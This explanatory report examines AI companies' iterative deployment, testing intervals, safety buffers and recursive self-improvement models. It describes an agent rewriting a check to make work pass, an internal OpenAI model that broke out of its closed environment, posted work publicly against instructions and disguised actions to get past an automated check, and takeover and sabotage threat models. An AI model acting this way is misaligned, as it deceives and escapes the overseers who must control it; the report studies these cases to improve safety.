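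With the last of these, a company whose model was dangerously good at biology might publish a vaccine that the model had designed and keep the model private. All four reduce what the outside world can do with a model, but they do little about the danger it might pose inside the company, where staff would still be using it. They also depend on the company keeping control of the model. In 2022, the British company Stability AI first gave people access to its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers, and the model's weights leaked twelve days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*. By OpenAI's own reasoning, restricting a model also means the company learns less, because fewer people use it. OpenAI acknowledges that it will have to balance its need for evidence against the need to manage risk.

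OpenAI ties these options to the level of risk and does not mention using them in response to a jump in progress. It also gives no measure of continuity, although some exist. The research group AI Impacts describes one in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, where the size of a jump is the number of years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. Model F in the invented series, which arrived twenty months ahead of the yearly trend, would be a jump of twenty months. AI Impacts is unconvinced by the arguments for a large jump in AI, so a company could adopt its measure without giving up the belief in continuity.

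Without a measure, OpenAI cannot set a threshold for how large a surprise would count against its view. It writes that it is "open to being wrong" about how progress will unfold, but it does not promise to return to its earlier caution if the view proves wrong. Its own argument implies that it should, because in a discontinuous world practising is "the only thing we can do". A developer that waits for the great leap to prove its view wrong will have no time left to practise, so it would have to decide in advance which smaller surprises should change its mind.

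### From Altman's 2023 essay to the 2025 statement

Altman had already made much of the statement's argument in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023). He described the first AGI as "just a point along the continuum of intelligence" and wanted OpenAI to release less powerful systems first, so that nobody would have only "one shot to get it right".

The reasoning was different, however. Altman wrote that a gradual transition to a world with AGI is *better* than a sudden one because it gives people and institutions time to understand what is happening, adapt the economy and put regulation in place. Releasing models in steps was a way to make the transition gradual. In 2025, OpenAI treats gradual progress as a fact about the world and presents its release policy as the right response to it. If AI turned out to be able to progress in jumps, one could still prefer gradual change, and that preference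 might even be a reason to slow down, but a policy based on the absence of jumps would no longer be justified.

Altman was also more explicit about the dangers. He predicted that an AGI able to speed up its own development could cause major changes surprisingly quickly, and that even a transition that starts slowly would probably go fast in its final stages. He thought a slower takeoff would be easier to make safe, and that the companies building AGI would probably need to coordinate to slow down at critical moments. He pledged that OpenAI would "significantly change our plans around continuous deployment" if the balance between the benefits and harms of releasing models shifted. That pledge gives no numbers and concerns harm, not jumps in capability, but it is firmer than anything in the 2025 statement about giving up iterative deployment.

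Altman has since moved towards expecting a faster takeoff. According to VibeCodeHQ's *Sam Altman: 'The World Is Not Prepared' for What's Coming in AI*, he said at an event in India in February 2026 that extremely capable models were coming soon and that it would be "a faster takeoff than I originally thought". VibeCodeHQ is a small website reporting a spoken remark, and Altman gave no dates or figures for it. Taken at face value, the remark is about speed, so it is compatible with a series of models that each improve only a little on the last. It fits less well with OpenAI's statement, which describes AI as growing more useful "steadily over the years" and counts the time society gets to adapt among the main benefits of releasing models in steps.

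## How iterative deployment works and which steps need continuity

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both expect to improve their safeguards by repeating the same loop. A developer evaluates a new model, releases it in stages, observes what happens, finds failures, builds mitigations and trains the next system using what it has learned. Some of these steps need continuity much more than others, although OpenAI's case for release treats the loop as a single method suited to a world where AI progress is continuous.

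Suppose a company builds an agent, a model that carries out long tasks by itself, to write software. The company's tests take a few minutes each and reveal nothing alarming. It gives the agent to two hundred of its own engineers, and plans to add some customers a month later and everyone else after that. In the third week, an engineer notices that the agent, unable to fix a bug, has rewritten the automatic check that reported it. The company finds ten more cases in its logs, all in long sessions, and works out that its training rewarded the agent whenever the checks passed. It changes the reward, adds a monitor that flags any edit to a check, and adds long sessions to its tests. It releases the agent to customers only after making these changes, and uses the corrected reward from the start when it trains the next agent.

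| Step | What continuity supplies | What is left after a jump |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate | Tests written for the last model still cover the range in which the new one falls, and the trend shows which harder tests to prepare. | Old tests can show that the model is stronger. If it gets nearly full marks, they cannot show how much stronger, and nobody has written tests for abilities that nobody foresaw. |
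| Release in stages | The developer can roughly guess the model's worst behaviour, so a small release carries a small risk. | A small release still limits how many people can misuse the model, but a few users, or the model itself, may now be able to do great damage. |
| Observe | Monitors tuned to the last model recognise most misbehaviour, and staff can follow most of the model's work. | Logs still record what the model did, but monitors and staff may not see what is wrong with it. |
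| Find failures | A new kind of failure tends to appear first in a mild or clumsy form. | The first failure that anyone sees may be the serious one. |
| Build mitigations | The developer has time, because the dangerous level is still some way off. | The developer builds its protections after the danger has arrived, and has to withdraw the model in the meantime if it still can. |
| Train the next system | Most lessons carry over, because the next model resembles this one. | Lessons from before the jump may not apply. Lessons from the new model help with its successor, unless another jump follows. |

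Staged release needs continuity least. If the company in the example feared that its next agent might be much stronger, it would have more reason to release it to only two hundred engineers at first, and might prefer five. Detailed logs and the power to withdraw a model also become more valuable when a developer knows less about what it has built. Continuity matters most when a developer applies lessons from one system to the next. A monitor that flags edits to checks will probably help against a slightly cleverer agent, but not against one that can switch the monitor off.

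Releasing a model in stages is safer than giving it to everyone at once in either of OpenAI's two worlds. But even a small release is riskier than none, and OpenAI justifies that extra risk largely by what it learns for later models. If those lessons don't carry over, much of the safety case for releasing the model at all disappears, and the main remaining reason to release it is its usefulness.

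### What each company expects to learn from release

Shah and colleagues use the term "observe and mitigate" for releasing a technology in stages and fixing what goes wrong. The approach relies on monitoring, incident reports and bug bounties, which reward outsiders for reporting flaws. Shah and colleagues favour it for most risks but not for severe harm, and leave society to decide exactly where severe harm begins. A self-driving car crash would not count as severe harm, because fatal crashes already happen regularly.

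For misuse, the loop of finding and fixing problems runs before release, using tests that simulate harm instead of observations of real harm. The developer works out how an attacker could cause severe harm, decides which capabilities a model would need to make this possible, and translates that capability threshold into a score on a test. It forecasts when a model will reach the score and prepares mitigations by then. A red team, testers who play the attacker, then tries to break the mitigations. Because real attackers may put in far more effort, the team gets advantages such as full knowledge of the defences.

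In this plan, releasing a model mainly helps Google DeepMind forecast, because users can reveal abilities that its testers missed. But by then the public already has the ability, and nobody has designed protection against its misuse. This hardly matters for most abilities, but if one is dangerous, Google DeepMind has to rely on continuity to keep it too weak or unreliable for severe harm when users discover it.

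OpenAI gives release a much larger role. It does not think it can predict every problem from theory, so it prefers to take small steps and measure before and after each release rather than work backward from an imagined end state. It learns from real use how people try to misuse its models, and uses this to direct research on the next generation of safeguards.

OpenAI is more guarded about the gravest risks in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which contains its actual rules. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks a capability most closely only if it meets five criteria, one of which is that the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. Learning from experience works worst for these risks, and OpenAI recognises in a footnote that entirely new risks may call for significant safeguards against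 harms that have never happened. The two companies are therefore closer on the gravest risks than their texts of spring 2025 suggest. They differ more over whether release is the main source of safety knowledge or a check on knowledge gained in other ways.

### How often a company tests its models

Models can become more capable between two rounds of testing without anyone noticing. A company can test often to limit these unnoticed gains and leave a safety buffer to cover those that still occur between tests.

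Both companies once gave a number for how often to test. In its draft *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (December 2023), OpenAI planned to run evaluations before, during and after training, as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change, including whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a major algorithmic breakthrough. Effective compute is the computation that goes into a model, adjusted for better software, so a method that gets the same result from half the computation counts as a doubling.

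Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework followed in May 2024. *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models* (Albergotti, 2024) reported that the company would test a model again whenever its training compute had grown sixfold, or after three months of fine-tuning (further training that adapts an existing model). In *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a critic explained that a buffer of at least the same sixfold size was meant to keep models from reaching a dangerous level between tests. The critic objected that the company only aimed to test at this interval and did not commit to it.

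In the invented series of models A to F, the score rose by ten points with each doubling of compute. The score could therefore rise by up to ten points between tests if developers tested at every doubling, and by about 26 if they tested at every sixfold increase. This calculation works only while compute predicts capability. After a jump, a developer can infer very little from the fact that compute has not yet doubled. OpenAI's rule about breakthroughs partly covered this case, although someone would have had to recognise the breakthrough before testing what it produced.

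Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page lists three later versions of its framework, and neither number appears in the testing rules of the latest, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Under those rules, the company assesses a new frontier model in full before its first external release, with a possible exception for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. After each further round of training, it checks whether the model has improved materially. It repeats the full assessment only if the improvement could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk.

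OpenAI now also ties its tests to deployment. It evaluates every frontier model it plans to release, any agent that substantially advances the frontier (including significant agents that only its own staff will use), and updates that prove unexpectedly capable. It can also test a model partway through development if its forecasts point to a severe risk. OpenAI (2026) called this framework the foundation of its approach when it published a companion document in May. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) records that the company applied the framework in August to a model that was still unreleased. Rules about when to test are common in the industry. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, found such rules in nine of twelve company policies.

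OpenAI does not explain why it dropped the doubling rule, but it says in the newer framework that advances in reasoning can unlock new capabilities with less training than before. That makes compute a poorer guide to when a test is due, whereas a rule tied to releases applies to a stronger model however it was developed. But the time between tests now depends largely on the company's release schedule, so no one can tell from the rule alone how much capability might build up before the next round.

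OpenAI has also put less weight on preparing for emergencies. In the 2023 draft it planned safety drills at least once a year, for staff to practise responding to fast-moving emergencies and test whether their response held up under business pressure. In 2025 it "deprioritized" the drills in favour of continually attacking its own safeguards to find weaknesses, though it kept a fast-track procedure for urgent risks. Attacking existing safeguards helps most when the next model resembles the last one, while drills prepare staff for a model that doesn't. The drills were the closest thing in OpenAI's plans to the emergency preparation that Mowshowitz wanted from Google DeepMind.

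### How wide a safety buffer has to be

Google DeepMind creates its buffer with alert thresholds, which it sets to flag any model that might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up and the buffer no longer looks adequate, it can test more often or move the thresholds. It can also adjust a threshold when a flagged model turns out to be far from the critical level. It gives no formula for any of these decisions.

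A simple condition, which is this reference's own and which neither company uses, shows what the buffer has to cover:

buffer ≥ g(D + L) + J

Here g is the gain in capability per month, D is the number of months between evaluations, L is the number of months needed to build mitigations, and J is the largest jump that might occur. The condition comes from the worst case, in which a model scores just below the level at which the company acts. By the next evaluation, D months later, capability has risen by gD. The company then starts to build mitigations, and capability rises by a further gL before they are ready. If a jump of size J also occurs during this time, the total gain is g(D + L) + J, and the company is safe only if the buffer is at least that wide.

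For example, let g be 14 points a year, roughly the recent rate on a broad capability index from the research group Epoch AI. Let D be three months, as in Google DeepMind's old rule for fine-tuning, and L six months. The six months are an assumption, although in one imagined scenario in OpenAI's 2023 draft, staff forecast a critical risk about that far ahead.

| Case | Trend gain over nine months | Jump | Buffer needed |
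|---|---|---|---|
| No jump | 10.5 | 0 | 10.5 |
| Jump of 5 points | 10.5 | 5 | 15.5 |
| No jump, but progress twice as fast | 21 | 0 | 21 |

In this example, doubling the speed of progress widens the required buffer by more than twice as much as the jump does. Approximate continuity limits the size of the jump (J) but not the speed of progress (g), so a company's buffer can be too narrow even if the company is right about continuity.

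Under this condition, testing every month instead of every three would reduce the required buffer from 10.5 points to about 8.2, while building protections in three months instead of six would reduce it to 7. If progress doubled in speed because effective compute was growing twice as fast, scheduling tests by growth in effective compute instead of calendar time would double their frequency, and the company would need a buffer of 17.5 points instead of 21. This could not reduce the buffer further, because more frequent tests do not shorten the time needed to build protections.

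The most effective measure is for a company to halt all capability gains while it builds its mitigations. The term for L then drops out, and the buffer needs to cover only 3.5 points, or 8.5 with the jump. Holding back a release has a similar effect for outside users, who never get access to the unprotected model, but it does little about dangers inside the company.

These figures are oversimplified. A general index is a poor measure of one dangerous ability, which may rise much faster than the average. The condition also assumes that tests reveal everything a model can do, whereas OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound, because people keep finding better ways to draw out a model's abilities. If testers underestimate a model by four points, a buffer of 10.5 is really 6.5. J is the hardest number to choose. A company could use the largest surprise in its own records,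 but the next one could be larger.

### A model whose failures the tests had missed

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes one complete cycle of iterative deployment inside the company. It concerns an internal model designed to work by itself for very long periods, the same one that had disproved a geometry conjecture by Paul Erdős. OpenAI had evaluated the model, but during limited, monitored internal use it showed unwanted behaviour that the evaluations had missed.

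Earlier models that ran into a restriction would stop and go back to the user, but this one often kept looking for a way round. In one case, while working on a public benchmark, it was told to report its results only on an internal channel, but the benchmark's own instructions asked for results in a public code repository. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, spent about an hour finding a weakness in its closed environment, and posted its work publicly. In another case, it tried to recover other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on. When an automated check blocked the attempt, it disguised its actions to get past the check.

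OpenAI concluded that its controls had been wrong to approve or block actions one at a time, because each action in such a sequence could look acceptable even though nobody would have approved the result. Its tests had a related fault, because OpenAI had designed them for shorter tasks.

The company paused access and made four changes. It turned the observed failures into new evaluations. It trained the model to remember instructions better over long sessions, because it had found that its models got worse at this the longer they worked. It built a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it and alert the user. It also gave users easier ways to inspect what the model had done. OpenAI then recreated a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved and tested the model in them with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions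 than before, and OpenAI restored limited access. On 20 July it reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since.

The replay is modest evidence that the repair worked. OpenAI gives no counts, and acknowledges that the model would not necessarily repeat the misbehaviour each time. It also tested the safeguards on situations it already knew about, so the result is weaker evidence about new kinds of failure. OpenAI classed the actions that got through as low in severity, but one was a command that would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop. The command timed out before it could run, so the outcome was partly luck.

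The case is better evidence for releasing models in stages. The tests missed the problem, but a small, monitored release revealed it before any customer had the model. This doesn't show that progress was continuous, and OpenAI neither calls the model a jump nor compares it with a trend. A model that keeps trying for an hour may differ only in degree from one that gives up after ten minutes, yet it may find a way out that the other misses. Mowshowitz feared something similar when he wrote that behaviour can change abruptly while capability improves smoothly.

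The failures were easy to learn from partly because they did little harm. The model had published a better way to train a small language model, and although OpenAI quickly closed the submission, other participants in the benchmark had already seen it. Six record-setting entries in a row cited it, including one by Anthropic's model Opus 4.7. Pausing a model does not take back what it has already made public, which would matter a great deal if the information were dangerous.

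The other is that the model did not hide what it was doing. When it got past the automated check, it stated its purpose explicitly in both its comments to the user and its written reasoning. If a model's failures gave no early sign, the developer would find nothing at this stage, however small the release.

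## Progress that is smooth in inputs but abrupt in time

Faster progress calls for a wider safety buffer even if capabilities never jump suddenly, and Google DeepMind thinks progress could become much faster. AI systems may soon do much of the research that produces better AI systems, which would then do more research. Shah and colleagues make this possibility a separate assumption of their plan, alongside approximate continuity.

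According to Google DeepMind's "An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security", once AI reaches expert level in machine-learning research, there is a "significant chance" of a large jump in capabilities relative to time. Automated research counts as an input, so a company could be right about approximate continuity and still have almost no time to react.

### A growth model for automated research

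How little time there would be depends on whether each improvement makes the next one come sooner or later. To examine this, Shah and colleagues borrow an equation from the economist Charles Jones, which Erdil and others had already applied to software:

growth rate of A = θ A^(−β) I^λ

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, or how much a system can do with a given amount of compute. I is the amount of research going into improving it, and θ is a constant that sets the overall speed. The exponent λ describes how much extra research helps. If λ is 1, doubling research doubles the growth rate. The exponent β describes how fast new ideas become harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate unless research increases.

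Now suppose that AI systems do all the research and run on a fixed stock of compute, c. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can do twice as much research, so I = cA. Putting this into the equation gives:

dA/dt = θ c^λ A^γ, where γ = λ − β + 1

If γ is 1, A doubles at regular intervals. If γ is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. If γ is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and growth is hyperbolic, so A becomes infinite at a finite date in the model. γ exceeds 1 exactly when the returns to research, measured by the ratio r = λ/β, exceed 1.

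For example, suppose β is 1 and the first doubling takes 12 months, after which the company has twice as much research. If λ is 1.5, the extra research alone would make growth about 2.8 times as fast. But ideas have also become harder to find, which halves the growth rate. Growth is therefore about 1.4 times as fast, and the second doubling takes 8.5 months. If λ is 0.83, the extra research does not quite offset this halving, and the second doubling takes 13.5 months.

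| Doubling of A | Months (λ = 1.5) | Research effort (λ = 1.5) | Months (λ = 0.83) | Research effort (λ = 0.83) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 1 | 12 | 1 |
| Second | 8.5 | 1.4 | 13.5 | 2.3 |
| Third | 6 | 2 | 15.2 | 5.1 |
| Fourth | 4.2 | 2.8 | 17.1 | 11.4 |

Research effort here is the amount of research under way multiplied by the months it takes, scaled so that the first doubling of efficiency takes 1 unit. When λ is 1.5, the doublings come faster and faster in calendar time, yet each takes about 40 per cent more effort than the one before. Progress therefore becomes steadily harder per unit of effort even as it explodes in calendar time, so automated research can satisfy Google DeepMind's assumption and still take people by surprise.

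In this case each doubling time is shorter than the last by the same proportion, so infinitely many doublings would fit into about 41 months. No real process can double infinitely often, so the equation must break down before then. Under the equation, the first ten doublings take nearly 40 months, and the next ten would take about five weeks. When λ is 0.83, ten doublings take about 18 years.

The figure of 0.83 is Erdil and colleagues' estimate of r for computer chess, where they had the best data. The estimate's standard error is 0.15, so the true value could well be above 1. For computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of problem-solving software, their median estimates were above 1, but not by a statistically significant margin. Shah and colleagues conclude only that hyperbolic growth is plausible and that the company should be ready for it. They also cite a survey of AI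 researchers in which the median respondent gave a 20 per cent chance of explosive growth within two years of machines outperforming people at every task.

A later paper, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), cites higher central estimates of r, between 1.2 and 1.9, for three areas of AI research. Its more than twenty co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI. The paper calculates that if r stayed at those levels after full automation and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. The timing depends on how long the first doubling takes. In the example with λ at 1.5, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 37 months if the first doubling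 takes twelve months, and after about 18 months if it takes six.

### What the model leaves out

The model's most serious omission is compute for experiments. It assumes that software improves through thinking alone, but AI researchers also have to train and test models to find out which ideas work. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that this omission makes the model too optimistic about growth. The model also holds the total stock of compute fixed, which biases it toward slower growth, since companies will probably keep adding compute.

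A small change to the equation, which Shah and colleagues do not make, shows how much experiments could matter. Suppose that research depends equally on thinking and on experiment compute, so that doubling only the thinking raises the research input by about 41 per cent. With λ at 1.5 and a fixed amount of experiment compute, successive doublings would take 12, 14.3 and 17 months, so progress would slow down instead of accelerating. More generally, if s is the weight of the part of the research input that AI can expand, growth is hyperbolic only when r × s exceeds 1. With r at 1.5, s must be more than two-thirds.

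Chan and colleagues find the evidence on this point mixed. The limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion if useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether they must, since small experiments may reveal little about what works at the largest scale, but researchers can already extrapolate from very small models in some cases and may get better at it.

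The same condition applies to any task that AI cannot take over. People who set priorities or judge results would slow everything else down if their work were important enough, and Chan and colleagues say there are no empirical data on which tasks will be hard to automate. Training data might also run short. They report that internet text is growing too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, models can instead learn from their own attempts, because a computer can quickly check the results, but in biology the feedback is slower and more expensive.

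Chan and colleagues also report that a large training run can take three months or more, and they observe that this could slow progress while widening the gap between one generation and the next. Wider gaps matter to a company that relies on intermediate models. In the example with λ at 1.5, the fifth doubling takes three months. Suppose that the company trains a new model every three months from then on, and that software efficiency follows the equation in between. Efficiency doubles between the first model and the second, almost triples between the second and the third, and rises nearly twelvefold between the third and the fourth. Progress stays on the curve throughout, but nobody has tested a model at any point between the third and the fourth. Companies might avoid such gaps by updating the same model repeatedly, which Chan and colleagues mention as a possible way round long training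 runs.

### Whether the assumption can still fail

Shah and colleagues' footnote on drastic acceleration does not count acceleration relative to time as a jump. This seems strange at first, because a developer with three days to prepare for the next model is in trouble whether progress is measured against time or inputs.

Their reason is that AI would also do much of the safety work. They write that a leap in calendar time would look closer to the trend when measured against the "cognitive labor" that had gone into analysing and preparing for it. If a thousand times as much research went into both capabilities and safety, a month would contain as much preparation as decades do now. Leaving time out of the footnote is therefore reasonable only to the extent that safety work accelerates as well. If safety work lags, the developer faces the same difficulty as after a jump, even though progress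 still counts as continuous under the assumption.

The assumption that progress is smooth in inputs could still be false. An automated researcher, like a human one, might find an idea that gives far more capability than the effort behind it would suggest. Shah and colleagues think such discoveries will matter but will not make overall progress jump, because researchers spread their effort over many smaller problems and tend to solve the easy ones first.

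Whether anyone could detect a failure of the assumption depends on how the company counts research effort. Suppose it replaces a thousand AI researchers with a thousand that each do twice as much work. If it counts copies, its inputs have not changed but progress has sped up, so progress has accelerated relative to inputs. If it counts work done, its input has doubled and the faster progress is expected. Shah and colleagues appear to mean work done, but that depends on how capable the systems are, which the assumption is meant to predict. In the growth model, where I = cA, plotting efficiency against research input gives a straight line whatever the value of r, so a company that measured effort this way could never find that the assumption had failed. It would need a separate estimate of research effort, made before the results came in, for example by giving AI systems and human researchers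 the same tasks.

Automation might also break the condition that inputs rise gradually. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems do research at expert level for about what today's systems cost to run, a single leading developer's compute could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. The assumption would apply, and might well hold, if that increase came over several years, but if it came within weeks of one new model, inputs would not have risen gradually and the assumption couldn't be used to predict what came next. Shah and colleagues write that the assumption would still hold under automated research, but they don't discuss how abruptly the automated workforce might arrive.

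### Filan's question about reaction time

Filan told Albanie he didn't see how an iterative approach could work if capabilities were growing extremely fast. He argued that the approach requires running an experiment, thinking about the result and building a mitigation, and that these steps take a certain amount of calendar time as long as people do them.

Albanie answered that Google DeepMind would measure how good its models were at research, project its safety buffers into the future, and reassess the risk at shorter and shorter intervals. Filan gave a numerical example, in which the company checks that its safeguards will hold for the next doubling of research input, and works out the safeguards for the stretch after that by the time the input has grown by a factor of 1.3. Albanie agreed. Filan then imagined these milestones coming every three days, and later every day and a half, which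 would be too fast even for the company's staff. He asked whether AI systems would have to do most of the work, and Albanie replied that this was "a fairly foundational component" in a fast regime.

He added that the difficulty of setting up such an arrangement was probably one of the reasons a risk assessment would lead to a halt. If the company could not become confident enough that continuing was safe, progress would have to stop. He thought it "highly plausible" that the lack of a strong safety case would be what held progress back.

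This is a clearer rule for stopping than anything in Google DeepMind's section on continuity, although it comes from one author in an interview and not from company policy. Under it, the company stops when it cannot justify continuing, so nobody has to decide whether progress has technically jumped. But preparing and judging a safety case takes time. In the example with λ at 1.5, suppose the company needs two months to reassess its safeguards for each doubling. It keeps up until the sixth doubling, which takes 2.1 months, and falls behind in the seventh, about three years after automation began. If it then cuts the work to one month, it keeps up for two more doublings, which gains it only about two and a half months. To keep going, it would have to shorten the review by 29 per cent with every doubling, which is possible only if people do less and less of it.

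Shah and colleagues expect AI to eventually do the vast majority of the thinking behind AI safety. They call the transition a period of elevated risk because people would have to make decisions very quickly, and they want to make AI's safety research easier for people to check. A misaligned system might sabotage that research, but they would treat it like any other misaligned system.

They think AI will probably speed up safety and capabilities research at roughly similar rates in the near term, because both involve tasks such as running experiments and building datasets. They find the longer term hard to predict, and say the company may need to invest more in safety if capabilities advance faster. Chan and colleagues point out that some defenses take longer to deploy than attacks, and that extra research would not remove this difference. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders can both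 work at the speed of software. But AI might design a virus and a vaccine equally fast, and the virus would then spread by itself, while people would have to manufacture the vaccine and give it to one person at a time. Chan and colleagues also consider the reliable use of AI to oversee AI an unsolved problem.

Filan was puzzled that Shah and colleagues say their approach is not primarily aimed at automating safety research, when so much seemed to depend on it. Albanie described the plan as a diversified portfolio that would concentrate on automation if progress accelerated. This makes sense while the speed of progress is uncertain, but the company would then rely most on automated safety research when it had the least time to check whether it worked.

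### What the measurements of 2026 show

The companies now publish figures on how much of their own research AI does. Chan and colleagues report that AI wrote over 80 per cent of Anthropic's approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. The share of Anthropic's research work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. According to *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, GovAI's web summary of Chan and colleagues' paper, OpenAI reported in September that its systems routinely complete research tasks that would take its staff days.

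These are the companies' own measurements, and they show who does the work, not how much faster the models improve. If AI writes most of the code while people still spend their time choosing experiments and waiting for results, research may speed up only a little. Chan and colleagues add that OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete.

METR has since measured the pace of progress at one company, Anthropic, where it worked from 12 August to 29 October 2026. It published its findings on 5 November. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's version of a broad capability index had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. According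 to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI but stressed that this figure was very uncertain. Anthropic's staff still used the models mainly as assistants.

The result is a real example of how the choice of axis affects whether progress looks smooth. Anthropic's progress accelerated over time, and it also accelerated relative to training compute, whose growth had not sped up to match. If METR is right about the cause, most of the acceleration would disappear if AI's work were counted as research effort. Nobody outside the company can check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduced. He wrote that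 the details were commercially sensitive and might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions make its work harder to check.

Infobae reports that METR also gave reasons to doubt the headline figure. The index measures tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, staff thought the latest model made them about twelve times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers, and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

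In the earlier example, a doubling of pace widened the required buffer from 10.5 points to 21, so even the present acceleration would matter to a company that had set its buffer by the old trend. The acceleration would also have been easy to miss from outside, because part of it appears only in models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at the public models could argue that the underlying rate had not changed. He also notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 15 to 30 per cent this year.

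An acceleration caused by AI need not sustain itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, model a loop in which better AI increases research output, which in turn improves AI. If a 10 per cent better system raised research output by 5 per cent, and that extra output made the next system 3 per cent better, each improvement would be smaller than the one before. They conclude from a rough calculation that such loops are not yet strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration but seem to be getting stronger. They also distinguish between narrow and broad capabilities, since AI might become better at AI research benchmarks without improving much at other work. Google DeepMind's assumption is about general capabilities, so a loop that improved only narrow ones would not test it directly.

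The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimated in September that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He expects very rapid progress but no sudden explosion soon, and concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. Chan and colleagues agree that the loop had not reached that threshold, but think gains from newer systems are probably approaching it.

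These estimates conflict less than they seem to. The values of r between 1.2 and 1.9 describe what would happen after full automation, while Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong the loops are now. By the r × s condition, a loop with r at 1.5 would still fade if AI supplied only half of the research input, but would accelerate once AI's share passed two-thirds. Finding a weak loop today is therefore limited evidence about a more automated company. To settle this, Chan and colleagues want developers to report how they divide research spending between people, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. Google DeepMind would need the same figures to check whether capability was still following its trend relative to inputs.

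METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop Anthropic's progress in the next twelve months, though it had little confidence in that conclusion. Several forecasters expected faster progress after reading its findings, including Paul Christiano, who in 2018 had argued for a gradual takeoff. Mowshowitz writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano now thinks very rapid progress may come very soon, that AI systems might take over within six to twelve months, and that developers should pause until alignment and security are in much better shape. Mowshowitz put the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 at less than half, and worried that some people were overreacting.

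## Whether smooth progress is enough

Even if both companies are right that each model will be only a little more capable than the one before, the consequences of a mistake could change abruptly. A developer can withdraw a weak model that misbehaves, find out what went wrong and try again, but if the model is strong enough to overpower everyone, nobody may get another chance. Everything people know about preventing that failure will also have come from models too weak to cause it.

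### The first critical try

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky called this problem the "first critical try". He allowed that human science might solve alignment given a hundred years and unlimited retries. But simple, robust solutions often take decades to find. For the first decades of neural networks, most researchers built them with a complicated and fragile function, the sigmoid, although a much simpler one works better. Yudkowsky expected people to face the first critical try with alignment methods that were still complicated and fragile.

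Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the gap between "before" and "after" central to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Before, an AI system can neither kill everyone nor resist attempts to change its goals. After, it must never try to kill everyone, because it would succeed. As a review in Lawfare pointed out, they fear future systems that would reason far better than any human, not existing ones. They want to stop development before anyone builds such a system.

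Yudkowsky returned to the argument in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. One of his examples is the Mars Observer, a NASA probe that stopped communicating in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Fuel and oxidiser vapours had probably leaked past a valve during the eleven-month flight, collected in the feed lines and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had flown earlier probes, knew the physics and could test equipment in a vacuum chamber, but no test on Earth reproduced eleven months of slow leakage without gravity. The probe travelled to Mars continuously, but this did not prevent the failure.

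Yudkowsky thinks AI developers are in a much worse position than NASA was. They can experiment safely only on systems too weak to kill them, and if such a system reasons correctly, it will not expect a takeover to succeed. Its good behaviour is therefore poor evidence of what it would do if it could win. He compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion.

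In a passage that a commenter quoted below the post, Paul Christiano had complained that Yudkowsky often blurs the claim that people must get alignment right on the first critical try with the claim that they can learn nothing about it from earlier experiments. Christiano expected people to learn a lot from such experiments. In the 2026 post, Yudkowsky accepts that people learn something from earlier systems, just as earlier probes helped the Mars Observer get as far as it did, but he doubts that they learn enough. As other commenters pointed out, the dispute is therefore about how much of what people learn from weak AI systems will hold for strong ones, and stories about probes and wars cannot show that.

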